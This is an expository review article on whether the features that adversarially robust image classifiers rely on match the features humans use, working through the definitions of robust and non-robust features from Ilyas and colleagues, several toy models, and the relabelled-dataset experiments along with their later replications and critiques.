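# Are Robust Features the Same as the Features Humans Use?

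## The claim that robust features are the features people use

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label such as "cat" or "frog". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure tunes the weights until the network correctly labels a large collection of example pictures. Around 2013, researchers described a weakness in these networks. For almost any picture that a network classifies correctly, an attacker can compute a faint alteration that people do not notice but that changes the network's answer. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. In the lecture *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment*, Mądry shows a photograph that a network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. Adding a certain pattern, multiplied by 0.005, changes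 the label to "airplane" with 99% confidence.

Random noise of that strength rarely fools a network. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues explain in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, that noise has to be very strong to do so. The boundary between two labels lies far from the picture in most directions but very close in a few, and the adversary searches for those few.

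A large enough alteration can turn a picture of a pig into a picture of an airplane, so the problem only makes sense if alterations are limited. Researchers set the limit by choosing a perturbation set, which is the set of alterations the adversary may make. It usually contains every alteration up to some fixed size, called the budget (written ε). Size is commonly measured in two ways. The ℓ∞ measure is the largest change to any one pixel value. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, give 4/255 as a common budget, which lets the adversary move every pixel value by up to 4 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 measure is the total length of the change (the square root of the summed squares), so the adversary can change many values slightly or a few values a lot. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be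 at Odds with Accuracy*, used an ℓ2 budget of 0.314, with pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour pictures in ten classes. That budget is enough to move each of the 3,072 values in such a picture by about 1.4 steps out of 255, or a single value by about 80.

The mathematics doesn't determine which changes to allow. Tsipras and colleagues allowed an ℓ∞ change of 0.3 for handwritten digits, sixty times the 0.005 they allowed for photographs, and noted that the right set of changes depends on the domain. Other researchers have studied rotations, shifts and smooth warps. Small pixel changes became the standard mainly because people can be expected to ignore them, and much of the argument below depends on that fact.

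The most successful defence is adversarial training, which runs one loop inside another. The inner loop searches for the allowed change to each training picture that most increases the network's error. It starts from a small random change, finds the direction that raises the error fastest, takes a step that way, brings the picture back within the allowed limit if the step went too far, and repeats. The outer loop then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on these altered pictures. The search then starts again, because the new weights are vulnerable to different changes.

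This takes more computing time, and it somewhat reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures when Tsipras and colleagues trained on full datasets. The protection is also partial. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four high-performing robust networks for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. These networks label 71.0% to 79.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, and 42.2% to 62.3% under a strong attack with a budget of 4/255. So a "robust network" is one that resists attack much better than a standard network, but it may still rely on some fragile patterns.

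### What counts as a feature

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that takes an input and returns a number, such as one that captures how "furry" an image is. A feature in this literature is a measurement, rather than a part of the cat as in everyday speech. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) applies the idea to a network by treating each unit in the second-to-last layer as a feature, since the network computes its label from a weighted sum of those units.

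A feature is useful if its value is correlated with the correct label. It is robust if it remains correlated after an adversary makes the worst alteration in the perturbation set, which is the set of allowed alterations. A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered pictures, but an allowed alteration can cancel or reverse the correlation. Whether a feature is robust depends on the dataset and the perturbation set, and allowing larger alterations can turn a robust feature into a non-robust one.

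Mouton and colleagues define a feature more simply, as a single learned property or concept, such as "cat ears". That is easy to remember, but it replaces the function with the body part. Most functions of 3,072 numbers don't measure anything people have a word for, and some of those functions may be robust.

### Where the tail and the ears come from

The cat example comes from the introduction of the 2019 paper, where Ilyas and colleagues observe that training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier will use any signal that helps. They write that a tail or ears are "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". That sentence is about what training favours. In it, they don't say whether tails and ears are robust, or claim that robust features are things like tails and ears.

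The team's blog post, also titled *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, makes the same point with a story. The Nets live on a planet called Erm and can see only 32-by-32-pixel images from a dataset named See-Far, which they sort into ten categories. The images mean nothing to them, but they get very good at sorting them and name the most predictive patterns, such as the "Toogit", which indicates a "1". They then come across a human paper in which somebody has added a "Gab", a well-known sign of a "4", to a "2". The Nets plainly see a "4" and cannot understand why the humans insist that nothing has changed. In his lecture, Mądry similarly renames "dog" and "cat" as "tap" and "toc", so that it is no longer obvious which differences between the pictures should count.

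The team supported this account with an experiment. They trained a network only on pictures whose new labels matched adversarial alterations but nothing that people could see, and it classified ordinary pictures far better than chance. This is good evidence that some of the alterations carry real information about the label. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a work of philosophy, discusses the question this leaves open, whether such features are "real" aspects of the world that people happen to miss.

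### A claim and its converse

In their abstract, Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as "highly predictive, yet brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". This implies that any useful feature people can make sense of is robust. The blog post reaches a similar conclusion from the slightly different premise that researchers only consider perturbation sets that leave human performance intact, and so "we expect humans to rely solely on robust features".

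The converse is that if a feature is robust, people use it. Neither the paper's claim nor the blog post's implies this. People could use none of the non-robust features and only half of the robust ones.

A made-up case shows how easily this could happen. Suppose the frog photographs in a collection are greener than the rest, with an average green value 40 steps higher on a scale of 0 to 255. An adversary with a budget of 4 can lower the green value of each frog photograph by 4 and raise that of the others by 4. This leaves a gap of 32, so average greenness is a robust feature for "frog". People do not use it that way, since they do not mistake a horse in a meadow for a frog. The association is realistic. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), which replies to critics of the paper, uses a link between "green background" and "frog" as an example of what a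 moderately accurate network might learn.

The expectation that people rely only on robust features also has a gap, though solid evidence against it would be harder to find. People may still name the right animal after an alteration removes a feature they use, because a judgement that draws on several cues can survive the loss of one. In a small picture, for example, a cat's whiskers are a few faint pixels, and an adversary might well erase them while people still recognised the cat by its ears.

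### Three meanings of "human"

Later papers often state the converse as if it came with the original claim, but their wordings amount to at least three different claims, which call for different tests. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) summarises the 2019 view as a division between "human-perceptible" robust features and "human-imperceptible" non-robust ones. *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020) describes robust features as "largely visible to humans". *Fast Training of Deep Neural Networks Robust to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) says they "tend to align more closely with human cognition". Mouton and colleagues describe them as "readily recognizable" after a small perturbation.

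The weakest version of the claim is that people can see the feature. Researchers can test this by showing people pictures with and without the feature and asking whether they can tell them apart. A stronger version is that people recognise the feature as belonging to the class, which researchers can test by showing it alone and asking what it is part of. The strongest version is that people use the feature when they classify. Researchers can test this by changing only the feature and checking whether people's answers change.

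In what follows, a human feature is one that people use to recognise something, since a definition based only on what people can see would include irrelevant features. Mądry cites a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a tumour malignant if the photograph had a ruler in it. The ruler is probably a robust feature of that dataset, because an adversary who can change each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255 would struggle to hide it. Everyone can see the ruler, but nobody thinks it is part of the tumour. People do know that paw pads are part of a cat, but they usually recognise a whole cat without using them, so the pads don't usually count as a human feature either.

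### How the two sets could relate

Four relations between the robust features of a task and the features that people use for it are worth considering, and different findings would refute each.

- The sets are identical. This is the identity claim, and it is the easiest to refute. One robust feature that people do not use would do it, and so would one feature that people use and an allowed alteration can cancel.
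- The human features lie inside the robust ones, with some robust features left over. This is what the blog post's argument supports. Rulers and green backgrounds are no threat to it, but a fragile feature that people use would refute it.
- The robust features lie inside the human ones, and people also use some fragile cues. Here the ruler is fatal and the whiskers are harmless.
- The sets partly overlap, so that each has members which the other lacks. No single example can refute this. Researchers would have to search hard for one kind of exception and keep finding none, or else find that the sets share nothing.

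The definition of a robust feature covers every function that passes the test, but an experiment examines only the features that one particular network has learned. If a robust network relies on a cue that people ignore, and the cue itself survives the allowed alterations, the identity claim is false. If the network relies only on cues that people use, that supports the claim but doesn't prove it, because there may be other robust features the network never learned. Robust networks also still fail under attack on a good share of pictures, so a single odd result may come from leftover non-robust features rather than from a robust feature that people ignore.

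### Who has leaned towards identity, and who has doubted it

The group around Mądry at MIT did most to popularize the idea, and its members mostly stated it in comparative terms. Tsipras and colleagues reason that people ignore small pixel changes and adversarial training makes a network ignore them too, so robust networks will be "more aligned with human vision than standard models". They write that the perturbation set "encodes some prior for human perception". A prior here is a preference for some solutions over others that the designer builds in before the network sees any data.

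Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) go somewhat further in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They suggest that standard networks rely on features "vastly different from what humans use, or even recognize", a phrase that separates two of the three meanings, using a feature and recognizing it. Training a network to resist changes that people also resist gives it more of the invariances of human perception, so they write that such networks "are encouraged to use similar features". They conclude that robust training induces a "human prior", and they support this with pictures generated from the networks' internal features.

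The argument is weakest where it moves from shared invariances to shared features. Two radiologists can both disregard film grain and still read a scan by different signs. Knowing what an observer ignores narrows down what the observer might be using, but knowing that the observer ignores small pixel changes rules out rather little. Engstrom and colleagues more or less grant this in the reply to critics, where they agree that such changes are "a very small subset" of the perturbations networks ought to withstand. Santurkar (2020) is more careful still, saying in a tutorial also titled *Adversarial Examples and Human-ML Alignment* that robust models can help "make progress towards bridging this gap" between the features networks use and those people use.

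*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports that robustness correlates with alignment between machine and human perception. It proposes that this is because more robust networks accept a narrower range of inputs as examples of a given concept. We would expect such a correlation if robust features and the features people use overlap and robust training enlarges the overlap, but it is equally compatible with many features belonging to only one of the two sets.

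Doubts appeared as early as 2020, when Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues wrote that the internal representations of robust networks were "seemingly closer to our human intuitions", but added "if this property were to be confirmed" and noted that a great deal of research already relied on it. The most direct challenge comes from Reznik and colleagues. They accept that images designed to sway robust networks often sway people too, but point out that a partial correspondence is enough to produce this effect. Adversarial training constrains a network only very close to natural images, and does not directly determine where the boundary between "lion" and "golden retriever" should run elsewhere. On images built to make two robust networks disagree, each network matched people's choices at about chance level. This is strong evidence against the claim that robust training gives a network human categories.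 It is less direct evidence against the claim that robust features are the features people use, because two observers could use the same features but weigh them differently, and so draw different boundaries.

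## What the definition of a robust feature does and does not imply

Whether robust features are the features people use depends partly on what "robust" means, which Ilyas and colleagues define mathematically. They consider a task with two classes, labeling one class (say, cats) y = +1 and the other y = −1. A feature f turns a picture x into a number f(x). They rescale every feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (typical spread) of 1 over the dataset, because otherwise a feature could look useful merely because its numbers are large.

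### The formulas in words

A feature is ρ-useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ, where ρ > 0.

A feature is useful if its value times the label, averaged over all pictures, is at least ρ. The product is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so a furriness score that is usually positive for cats and negative for everything else counts as useful.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful if

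E[ min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, where γ > 0.

Here Δ(x) is the perturbation set, and δ is one of the changes in it. The definition requires the product to average at least γ even after the adversary makes whichever allowed change lowers it most for each picture. The minimum is inside the average, so the adversary can choose a different change for each picture.

A useful non-robust feature is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0 but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0. The adversary can push the feature's average correlation with the true label below zero, and the feature then tends to indicate the wrong class.

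Because these are averages, a useful feature can still mislead on particular pictures. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared a standard and a robust network on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. Only the robust network was right on 2,140 of them (4.3%), and only the standard network was right on 5,002. After the researchers removed the finest detail from the 2,140 photographs, the standard network got 31.8% of them right. This suggests that fragile detail had misled it on some of them, perhaps a third. The evidence is weaker for the rest, since any two networks differ in some of their mistakes.

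Other researchers use slightly different formulas, which can change whether a feature counts as robust. Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, count correct answers instead of measuring correlation. They call a feature robust if the adversary cannot reduce its accuracy to about zero. Suppose a feature is +1 for every cat and −1 for everything else, and the adversary can flip it on 90% of pictures. The worst-case average is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, so the feature is non-robust under the 2019 formula. It is robust under Tsilivis and Kempe's definition because it still gives the right answer on 10% of pictures. They also found that the robust features of a standard model, used alone, were not enough for robust classification. This is less surprising given that a feature can meet their definition even if the adversary can make it wrong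 on most pictures.

### Where people enter the definition

None of these formulas includes what people see, recognise or use. People supply the labels, but a label records only that a picture shows a cat, not how anyone could tell. People otherwise matter only through the choice of Δ, when a researcher picks changes that people should ignore.

The definition applies even when no people are involved. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses an artificial dataset in which robust features are strong signals and non-robust features are weak ones that a small change can erase. Informal versions of the definition often involve people, as when Mouton and colleagues ask that a robust feature remain recognisable, but the formula requires only the correlation.

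### A background and some whiskers

A small example shows how much the features that the formula counts as robust can differ from the features people use. The pictures are greyscale, 224 by 224 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. In cat pictures, a background patch of 10,000 pixels is 0.1 brighter than a neutral grey, and in the other pictures it is 0.1 darker. The whiskers cover 50 pixels, each 0.2 brighter than neutral in cat pictures and 0.2 darker in the others. There is no noise, so each feature predicts the label perfectly. We assume that people recognise cats partly by their whiskers and ignore the background.

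To cancel a feature, the adversary has to move all of its pixels back to neutral. The ℓ2 length of that change is the shift times the square root of the number of pixels:

- Background: 0.1 × √10,000 = 10.
- Whiskers: 0.2 × √50 = 1.41.

Reversing a feature, so that a cat picture has the values of a non-cat picture, takes a perturbation twice as large as removing it. For the whiskers, that perturbation has an ℓ2 norm of 2.83. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can therefore reverse the whiskers completely but can remove less than a third of the background signal, so the whiskers are non-robust and the background is robust.

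The result changes under the ℓ∞ measure, which limits the change to each pixel separately. A budget of 4/255, about 0.016 on this brightness scale, is far too small to cancel a shift of 0.1 or 0.2, regardless of how many pixels shift, so both features are robust.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), a comment on the 2019 paper, gives a formula for the worst-case usefulness of features that are weighted sums of pixel values. It equals ordinary usefulness minus a penalty proportional to the budget. In the whiskers example, ordinary usefulness is 1, and the penalty is the budget divided by the size of the change needed to cancel the feature. The table adds a third feature, a very faint tint over the whole picture.

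| Feature | Pixels | Shift | ℓ2 length needed to cancel | Worst-case usefulness, ℓ2 budget 3 | Worst-case usefulness, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background patch | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Whiskers | 50 | 0.2 | 1.41 | −1.12 | 0.92 |
| Faint overall tint | 50,176 | 0.015 | 3.36 | 0.11 | −0.05 |

The whiskers fail to be robust only under ℓ2, where a large feature can be robust even if it is faint. The tint fails only under ℓ∞, where only contrast matters and the whiskers have more contrast than the background.

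Including noise wouldn't change these verdicts, because random variation in the pixels would shrink the usefulness and the penalty by the same factor, leaving the sign of the result the same. The budgets are not unusual either, since Zhang and colleagues include robust networks trained with each of them. A finding about "robust features" under one budget therefore may not hold under another. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge this about their own experiments, which all used networks built for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255.

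*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* gives a cat's whiskers and a dog's nose as examples of small, predictive parts of a larger robust pattern that non-robust features might respond to. The numbers in the whiskers example are invented.

### What a perfect perturbation set would achieve

One objection is that the ℓ2 budget of 3 is too large. Reversing the whiskers changes each of their pixels by 0.4, or 102 steps out of 255, which people would notice. The argument that people rely only on robust features assumed a perturbation set that leaves human performance intact.

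The objection is fair, but no single ℓ2 budget fixes the problem. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple using a change of ℓ2 length 19, although random noise of the same length is imperceptible. They note that any dataset with small objects has this problem, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) make the same point about ℓ∞ in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours can each change pixel values in a photograph of a rose hip by up to 240 out of 255 and leave it recognisable, while another change with the same maximum turns it into an image of a different class.

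If somebody could write down a perturbation set containing exactly the changes that people do not notice, the only non-robust features would be those made of differences people cannot see. The whiskers would then be robust, but so would the background, because people would notice a light patch of 10,000 pixels turning dark.

A perfect set would not make a network use the whiskers either. In the example, a network that used only the background would classify every picture correctly, whether or not the adversary had altered it, so it could have a perfect robustness score while ignoring the one feature that people use.

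Tramèr and colleagues prove a similar result in a toy model. A hidden variable z is +1 or −1, and a human labeller infers it from a first measurement, which equals z/2. A second measurement, which is always +1 or −1, agrees with z only 50.5% of the time in the world at large. But datasets tend to leave out unusual cases, so in a cleaned dataset the two might agree 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the second measurement is then about 99% accurate, even against an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.99. That adversary can reverse the first measurement, because doing so takes a budget of just over 0.5. An adversary with a budget of 0.4 can reverse neither measurement, but the second is still a robust feature that the labeller never uses.

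The number of bright pixels in a picture of a handwritten digit may be a real-world example of a robust feature that is incidental to the class. In the standard MNIST collection, this count is fairly predictive of an "8" and withstands perturbations within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, although it presumably has little to do with being an "8" in general.

Researchers have tried to get closer to the perfect set. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes training against all imperceptible changes. Identifying these exactly would require a person to judge them, so the method uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look. These estimates correlated well with people's judgements. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that attackers can fool such learned distances too. They instead measure how far a change moves a picture towards training pictures of other classes. This separates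 harmless blur from a change of class, but photographs of cats and dogs also differ in their backgrounds. Unless the designer also marks which pixels belong to the animal, a change of background may well count as a move towards another class, and the adversary would not be allowed to make it.

A larger set of allowed changes would include every change that leaves people's answer the same, even visible ones. The adversary could then swap backgrounds, so the background would no longer be robust. But whiskers would probably not be robust either, nor would any other cue that people use but can do without. Only the judgement people make from all the cues together would be sure to remain robust, so the robust features still would not match the individual features people use.

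A distance that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would also be extremely hard to build. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as solving the classification task itself, because anyone who had it could classify a new picture by finding the nearest labelled one.

### The two-Gaussian model

Although the perturbation set doesn't define human features, robust training does use it, and Ilyas and colleagues work out exactly how in a simple case. Each input is a list of numbers. Inputs of class +1 form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around a point μ, and inputs of class −1 form a cloud of the same shape around −μ. The covariance matrix Σ describes how widely the clouds spread in each direction. When the directions are uncorrelated, the best standard classifier weights each direction by the gap between the classes divided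 by the variance, so it relies heavily on directions in which the inputs barely vary.

If two directions have variances of 4 and 0.25, their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. A step of length 1 is then half a standard deviation in the first direction and two standard deviations in the second. Both steps use the same amount of the adversary's ℓ2 budget, but the second is four times as long in Mahalanobis distance, which measures length in standard deviations.

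The first theorem ties vulnerability to this mismatch. It gives the adversary a price C for the size of a change instead of a fixed budget, and shows that the attack raises the standard classifier's loss by

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d,

where d is the number of directions, I is the identity matrix and tr adds up the entries on the diagonal. For a given total variance, this is smallest when the variance is the same in every direction, so that the two measures of distance agree up to scale. With C = 4 and variances of 1 and 1, the extra loss is 1.56. With variances of 1.5 and 0.5 it is 3.44. Matching the measures reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it.

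The second theorem describes what robust training learns. The estimate of μ stays correct, but in place of the true covariance Σ the classifier learns

Σᵣ = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² ),

where λ falls as the budget grows. With no adversary, 1/λ is zero and the formula returns Σ. As the budget grows, the identity matrix, which represents the adversary's equal treatment of all directions, gains influence. Robust training thus blends the data's measure of distance with the adversary's. For variances of 4 and 0.25, a budget of about 0.33 gives λ = 4, and the learned variances are 4.49 and 0.65. If the gap between the classes is the same in both directions, the standard classifier gives the second direction 16 times the weight of the first, and the robust classifier gives it about 7 times the weight. The robust classifier still relies mostly on the more fragile direction, only less so.

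The third theorem concerns the gradient, the direction in which changing an input raises the classifier's score fastest. Researchers had noticed that gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people. In the model, the worst-case angle between the gradient and the line joining the centres of the two classes is smaller for the robust classifier. For the variances above, it falls from about 62 degrees to about 48. This may explain why such gradients look more like the difference between two classes. But the difference between the average cat picture and the average dog picture includes any difference in their backgrounds, so a better-aligned gradient need not correspond to features people use.

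The model is deliberately simple, and the proof of the second theorem uses a slightly altered adversary that matches the original only as the number of directions becomes very large. The theorem also applies only up to some maximum budget. Within those limits, it supports the view of robust training as a prior, but that prior favors features that fit the ℓ2 measure. It would favor human features only if people judged similarity by ℓ2 length, and the goldfinch and pineapple examples show that they do not.

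### When robust training favours irrelevant features

The Gaussian model doesn't distinguish relevant directions from irrelevant ones. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) adds that distinction. In its model, the learner predicts a number that depends only on "core" features, but "spurious" features are correlated with the core ones. The prediction is a weighted sum of all the features. The adversary can shift it by up to the budget times the norm of the weights, and which norm applies depends on how the budget limits the adversary.

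Suppose that a core feature and a spurious feature always have the same value. A learner makes identical predictions whether it puts a weight of 1 on the core feature or ½ on each. The damage an ℓ2 adversary can do is proportional to the Euclidean length of the weight vector, which is 1 in the first case and √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.71 in the second. Splitting the weight reduces the damage by 29%, so robust training favours it. For an ℓ∞ adversary, the damage is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which is 1 either way, so splitting doesn't help. But if the spurious feature has three times the scale, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives the same predictions and reduces the ℓ∞ adversary's damage to a third.

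In practice the correlation is imperfect, so the learner has to trade accuracy against protection. Moayeri and colleagues computed the best weights for a case with two core and three spurious features. Under ℓ1 and ℓ2 budgets (ℓ1 limits the sum of the changes), reliance on the spurious features rose with the budget. Under ℓ∞ it rose only when the spurious features had the larger scale. They also report that real robust networks rely on backgrounds more than standard ones. The theory alone shows that robust training can move a model away from the relevant features, even when a standard learner would have used only those.

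### A non-robust feature made from a robust one

Another weakness of the definition concerns non-robust features. Goh looked for useful non-robust features among simple weighted sums of pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures of trucks and frogs. Of the basic patterns he examined, those with fine detail were less robust but also less useful, and none were both useful and non-robust. He could, however, build such features in two ways.

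A feature can be useful but non-robust if it pools many weak signals, as in a model from Tsipras and colleagues. In this model, one strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak features, each a noisy number whose mean leans very slightly towards the label. With 10,000 weak features that each lean by 0.03 and have a standard deviation of 1, their average predicts the label more than 99% of the time. An ℓ∞ adversary with a budget of 0.06 can make every weak feature lean the other way, but needs a budget of more than 1 to reverse the strong feature. The pooled feature is what most people mean by a useful non-robust feature, because it carries real information but a tiny change reverses it.

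The other way is to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Suppose the first is the outline of a cat, scored +1 or −1 and always correct, and the second is a faint speckle pattern unrelated to the label. The adversary can shift the outline score by only 0.1 but the speckle score by 10. Adding the two scores and dividing by √2, which keeps the standard deviation at 1, gives a mixture with a usefulness of 0.71, all of it from the outline. But the adversary can lower this by about 7.1, mostly through the speckle, so the worst-case usefulness is about −6.4. The mixture is therefore a useful non-robust feature by the formula, although its only information about the label comes from an outline that anybody can see.

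Engstrom and colleagues accept in their reply that the definition allows such mixtures, but argue that they cannot explain the experiment in which a network learned from pictures with wrong labels. In the strictest version of that experiment, a fixed rule turns each old label into a new one, so that every cat picture, for example, is labelled "dog". If the original network had used only mixtures, the adversary would have altered just the useless speckle. The pictures labelled "dog" would still show the outline of a cat, and a network trained on them would learn to call cats dogs. But the trained networks did well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, so some of the alterations must have carried real information about the new class.

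This is a good defence of the claim that informative fragile features exist, but it doesn't help to classify any particular feature. A unit in a network that fails the robustness test may be measuring a fragile signal that people cannot see, or a cat's outline with some speckle mixed in. Goh calls finding a concise definition that separates the two cases an open problem, and Engstrom and colleagues agree that finding a more precise definition is an important research direction.

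## Experiments that remove robust or non-robust features from training data

Researchers can study robust and non-robust features by experiment, even without a sharper definition. Training pushes a network towards features that predict the labels in its training set. Researchers can therefore rewrite the set so that one kind of feature no longer predicts the labels, train an ordinary network on it, and test that network on unmodified pictures. Ilyas and colleagues built four such sets in 2019. Other groups have since reproduced the main results, and most of the disagreement has been about how to interpret them.

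### How the team built the four sets

The team used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The robustified set should contain only the features that a robust network uses. To make a "frog" for it, the team does the following:

1. Show a frog photograph to a robust network and record the activations, or output values, of the units in its second-to-last layer.
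2. Pick another training picture at random, perhaps a truck.
3. Change the truck's pixels in small steps (1,000 of them for CIFAR-10) to bring the robust network's activations as close as possible to those for the frog.
4. Label the result "frog".

Starting from a random picture removes the other features as predictors of the label. Any feature the robust network does not use should stay as it was in the truck picture, which the team chose without regard to its class. This works only if changing the features the network uses leaves all the others unchanged, which the paper states as an assumption.

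The control set comes from the same procedure, with a standard network instead of the robust one. Its pictures mostly still resemble their starting pictures, so a person sees something like a truck labelled "frog".

To build the two relabelled sets, the team starts with an ordinary picture, such as one of a cat, and chooses a target class. It then alters the picture with an adversarial attack so that a standard network assigns it the target label, and stores the altered picture under that label. The attack's ℓ2 budget, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, is small enough that the cat still looks like the same cat. In one set, the target is random for each picture, so visible features no longer predict the label. In the other, a fixed rule moves every class to the next one in the list, so every CIFAR-10 cat is labelled "deer" and visible features indicate the wrong class.

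### What the networks learned

The table gives the results for the robustified set and its control on CIFAR-10. All accuracies are for the original test pictures.

| Training set | Training method | No attack | ℓ2 budget 0.25 | ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robustified | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
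| Control | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robustified set thus produced a fairly robust network without using adversarial examples during its training. The control shows that the procedure itself does not create robustness. The team also got the same pattern when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the set, so the images do not merely encode one network's weights. The paper shows the robust accuracies for Restricted ImageNet only in a chart.

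Networks trained on robustified pictures are still much less robust than adversarially trained ones. When the robustified pictures were made starting from random noise, a network trained on them had an accuracy under attack, with a budget of 0.25, of 77.33% on its training pictures, 62.49% on new robustified pictures and 48.27% on ordinary test pictures. So some of the robustness did not carry over to new pictures, and more was lost because robustified pictures differ from real ones.

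The relabelled sets gave the more surprising results:

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet figures are harder to judge, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 ImageNet categories that the team grouped. If the test set has the same proportions, a network that always answered "dog" would score about 58%. Training on the relabelled sets doesn't teach a network to do that, but the CIFAR-10 results are the safer evidence.

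A further test shows which cues the network followed under the fixed rule. The network scored only 16.2% against the shifted labels, where "deer" counts as the right answer for a cat, and 43.7% against the true ones. When the team instead made the fixed-rule set by attacking a robust network, the scores were 65.5% for the shifted labels and 5.8% for the true ones. This would be expected if small changes can barely move a robust network's features. The altered pictures would then carry little information about the new class, leaving only the visible cat to learn from.

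These results are old and come from small images, but later experiments support them. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the relabelled CIFAR-10 sets and got 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule. Mouton and colleagues repeated the random version on five sets of medical images. Accuracy was 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

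### What the experiments say about people

The fixed-rule result is strong evidence that patterns that mean nothing to people can generalise to new pictures, so people do not use every useful feature in these datasets.

The robustified set is much weaker evidence about human features than its pictures make it seem. It contains whatever features one robust network uses, and no one checked with people whether those were human features. If that network relied on green backgrounds to recognise frogs, the procedure would tint the truck picture green and pass the same cue on to the new network. The accuracies in the table could be the same whether the robust network relied on frogs' eyes or on ponds.

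Eric Wallace, another commenter on the 2019 paper, suggested that the second network, trained on the relabelled sets, is simply distilling the first, meaning that it copies what the first one learned. Engstrom and colleagues answered that this restates their own hypothesis, since copying features would not help on new pictures unless those features really predicted the class. That is a good answer to the worry that the result is an artefact, and it also confirms that these sets contain only the features of a particular network.

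### Leaked robust features

Random relabelling has a flaw, because a network can still learn a robust feature from a set that was supposed to have none. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling makes the feature and the label unrelated, but the attack then shifts the feature by 0.1 towards whichever label the picture received, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network that learns from this correlation that high values mean "cat" will always be right on ordinary pictures, where the values are +1 and −1.

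In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured how much a classifier could learn from robust features in the relabelled sets. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and checked by formula that its ten weighted sums of pixel values were robust. He then trained a new classifier on each relabelled set using only those ten sums. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 23.5% with random targets and 6.81% with the fixed rule, compared with 10% for guessing.

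Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total matches the Restricted ImageNet result. He used CIFAR-10, where the total is 63.3%, so leakage could explain a larger share than his comparison suggests. The 23.5% is also only a lower bound, because more complicated robust features might leak more. Engstrom and colleagues accept the point and reply that they designed the fixed-rule set partly to address it, because a small push cannot reverse a robust feature that already points to the wrong class. Goh agrees that the fixed-rule result is more reliable, so 43.7% is a better figure to use than 63.3%. Mouton and colleagues used only random targets, so their medical results may include some leakage too.

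### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples are bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network that reflect nothing in the data, although the title of the earlier 2019 paper suggests that none are. An ordinary attack that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as an airplane might make the picture slightly bluer, because airplanes usually appear against the sky, and so add real information about airplanes. To prevent this, Nakkiran searched for changes that made one network classify the picture as an airplane while ten other networks, trained the same way from different random starting weights, still classified it as a dog.

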